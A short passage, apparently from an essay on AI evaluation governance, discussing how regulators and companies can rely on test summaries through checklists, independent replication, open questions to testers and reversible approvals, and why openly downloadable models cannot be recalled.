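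This is a sound objection to any claim that a checklist guarantees completeness, but readers seldom need a guarantee. They need the chance that a missing fact would reverse their decision to be small relative to the harm a mistake would do. Only a few facts could change the software company's decision, and it would soon discover most surprises by using the product. For the regulator, almost anything about the model's abilities might matter, so even a very long checklist could leave out something important.

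Independent repetition is probably the best of the three remedies for this problem, because a new team chooses its own tasks and settings and so may find a fact that nobody had thought to list. Consistency checks help only if someone has already written the fact down. Asking the people who ran the test an open question, such as what worries them most about the result, can also reveal something unexpected if they feel free to answer.

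A reader with a lot at stake can also make the decision easier to reverse. A regulator could accept a developer's conclusion for three months, or until the next change to the model or its safeguards, and require the developer to report anything that contradicts it. This works when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can restrict or withdraw it. If the developer releases the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall the copies, so a regulator should not approve such a release based on a summary alone.
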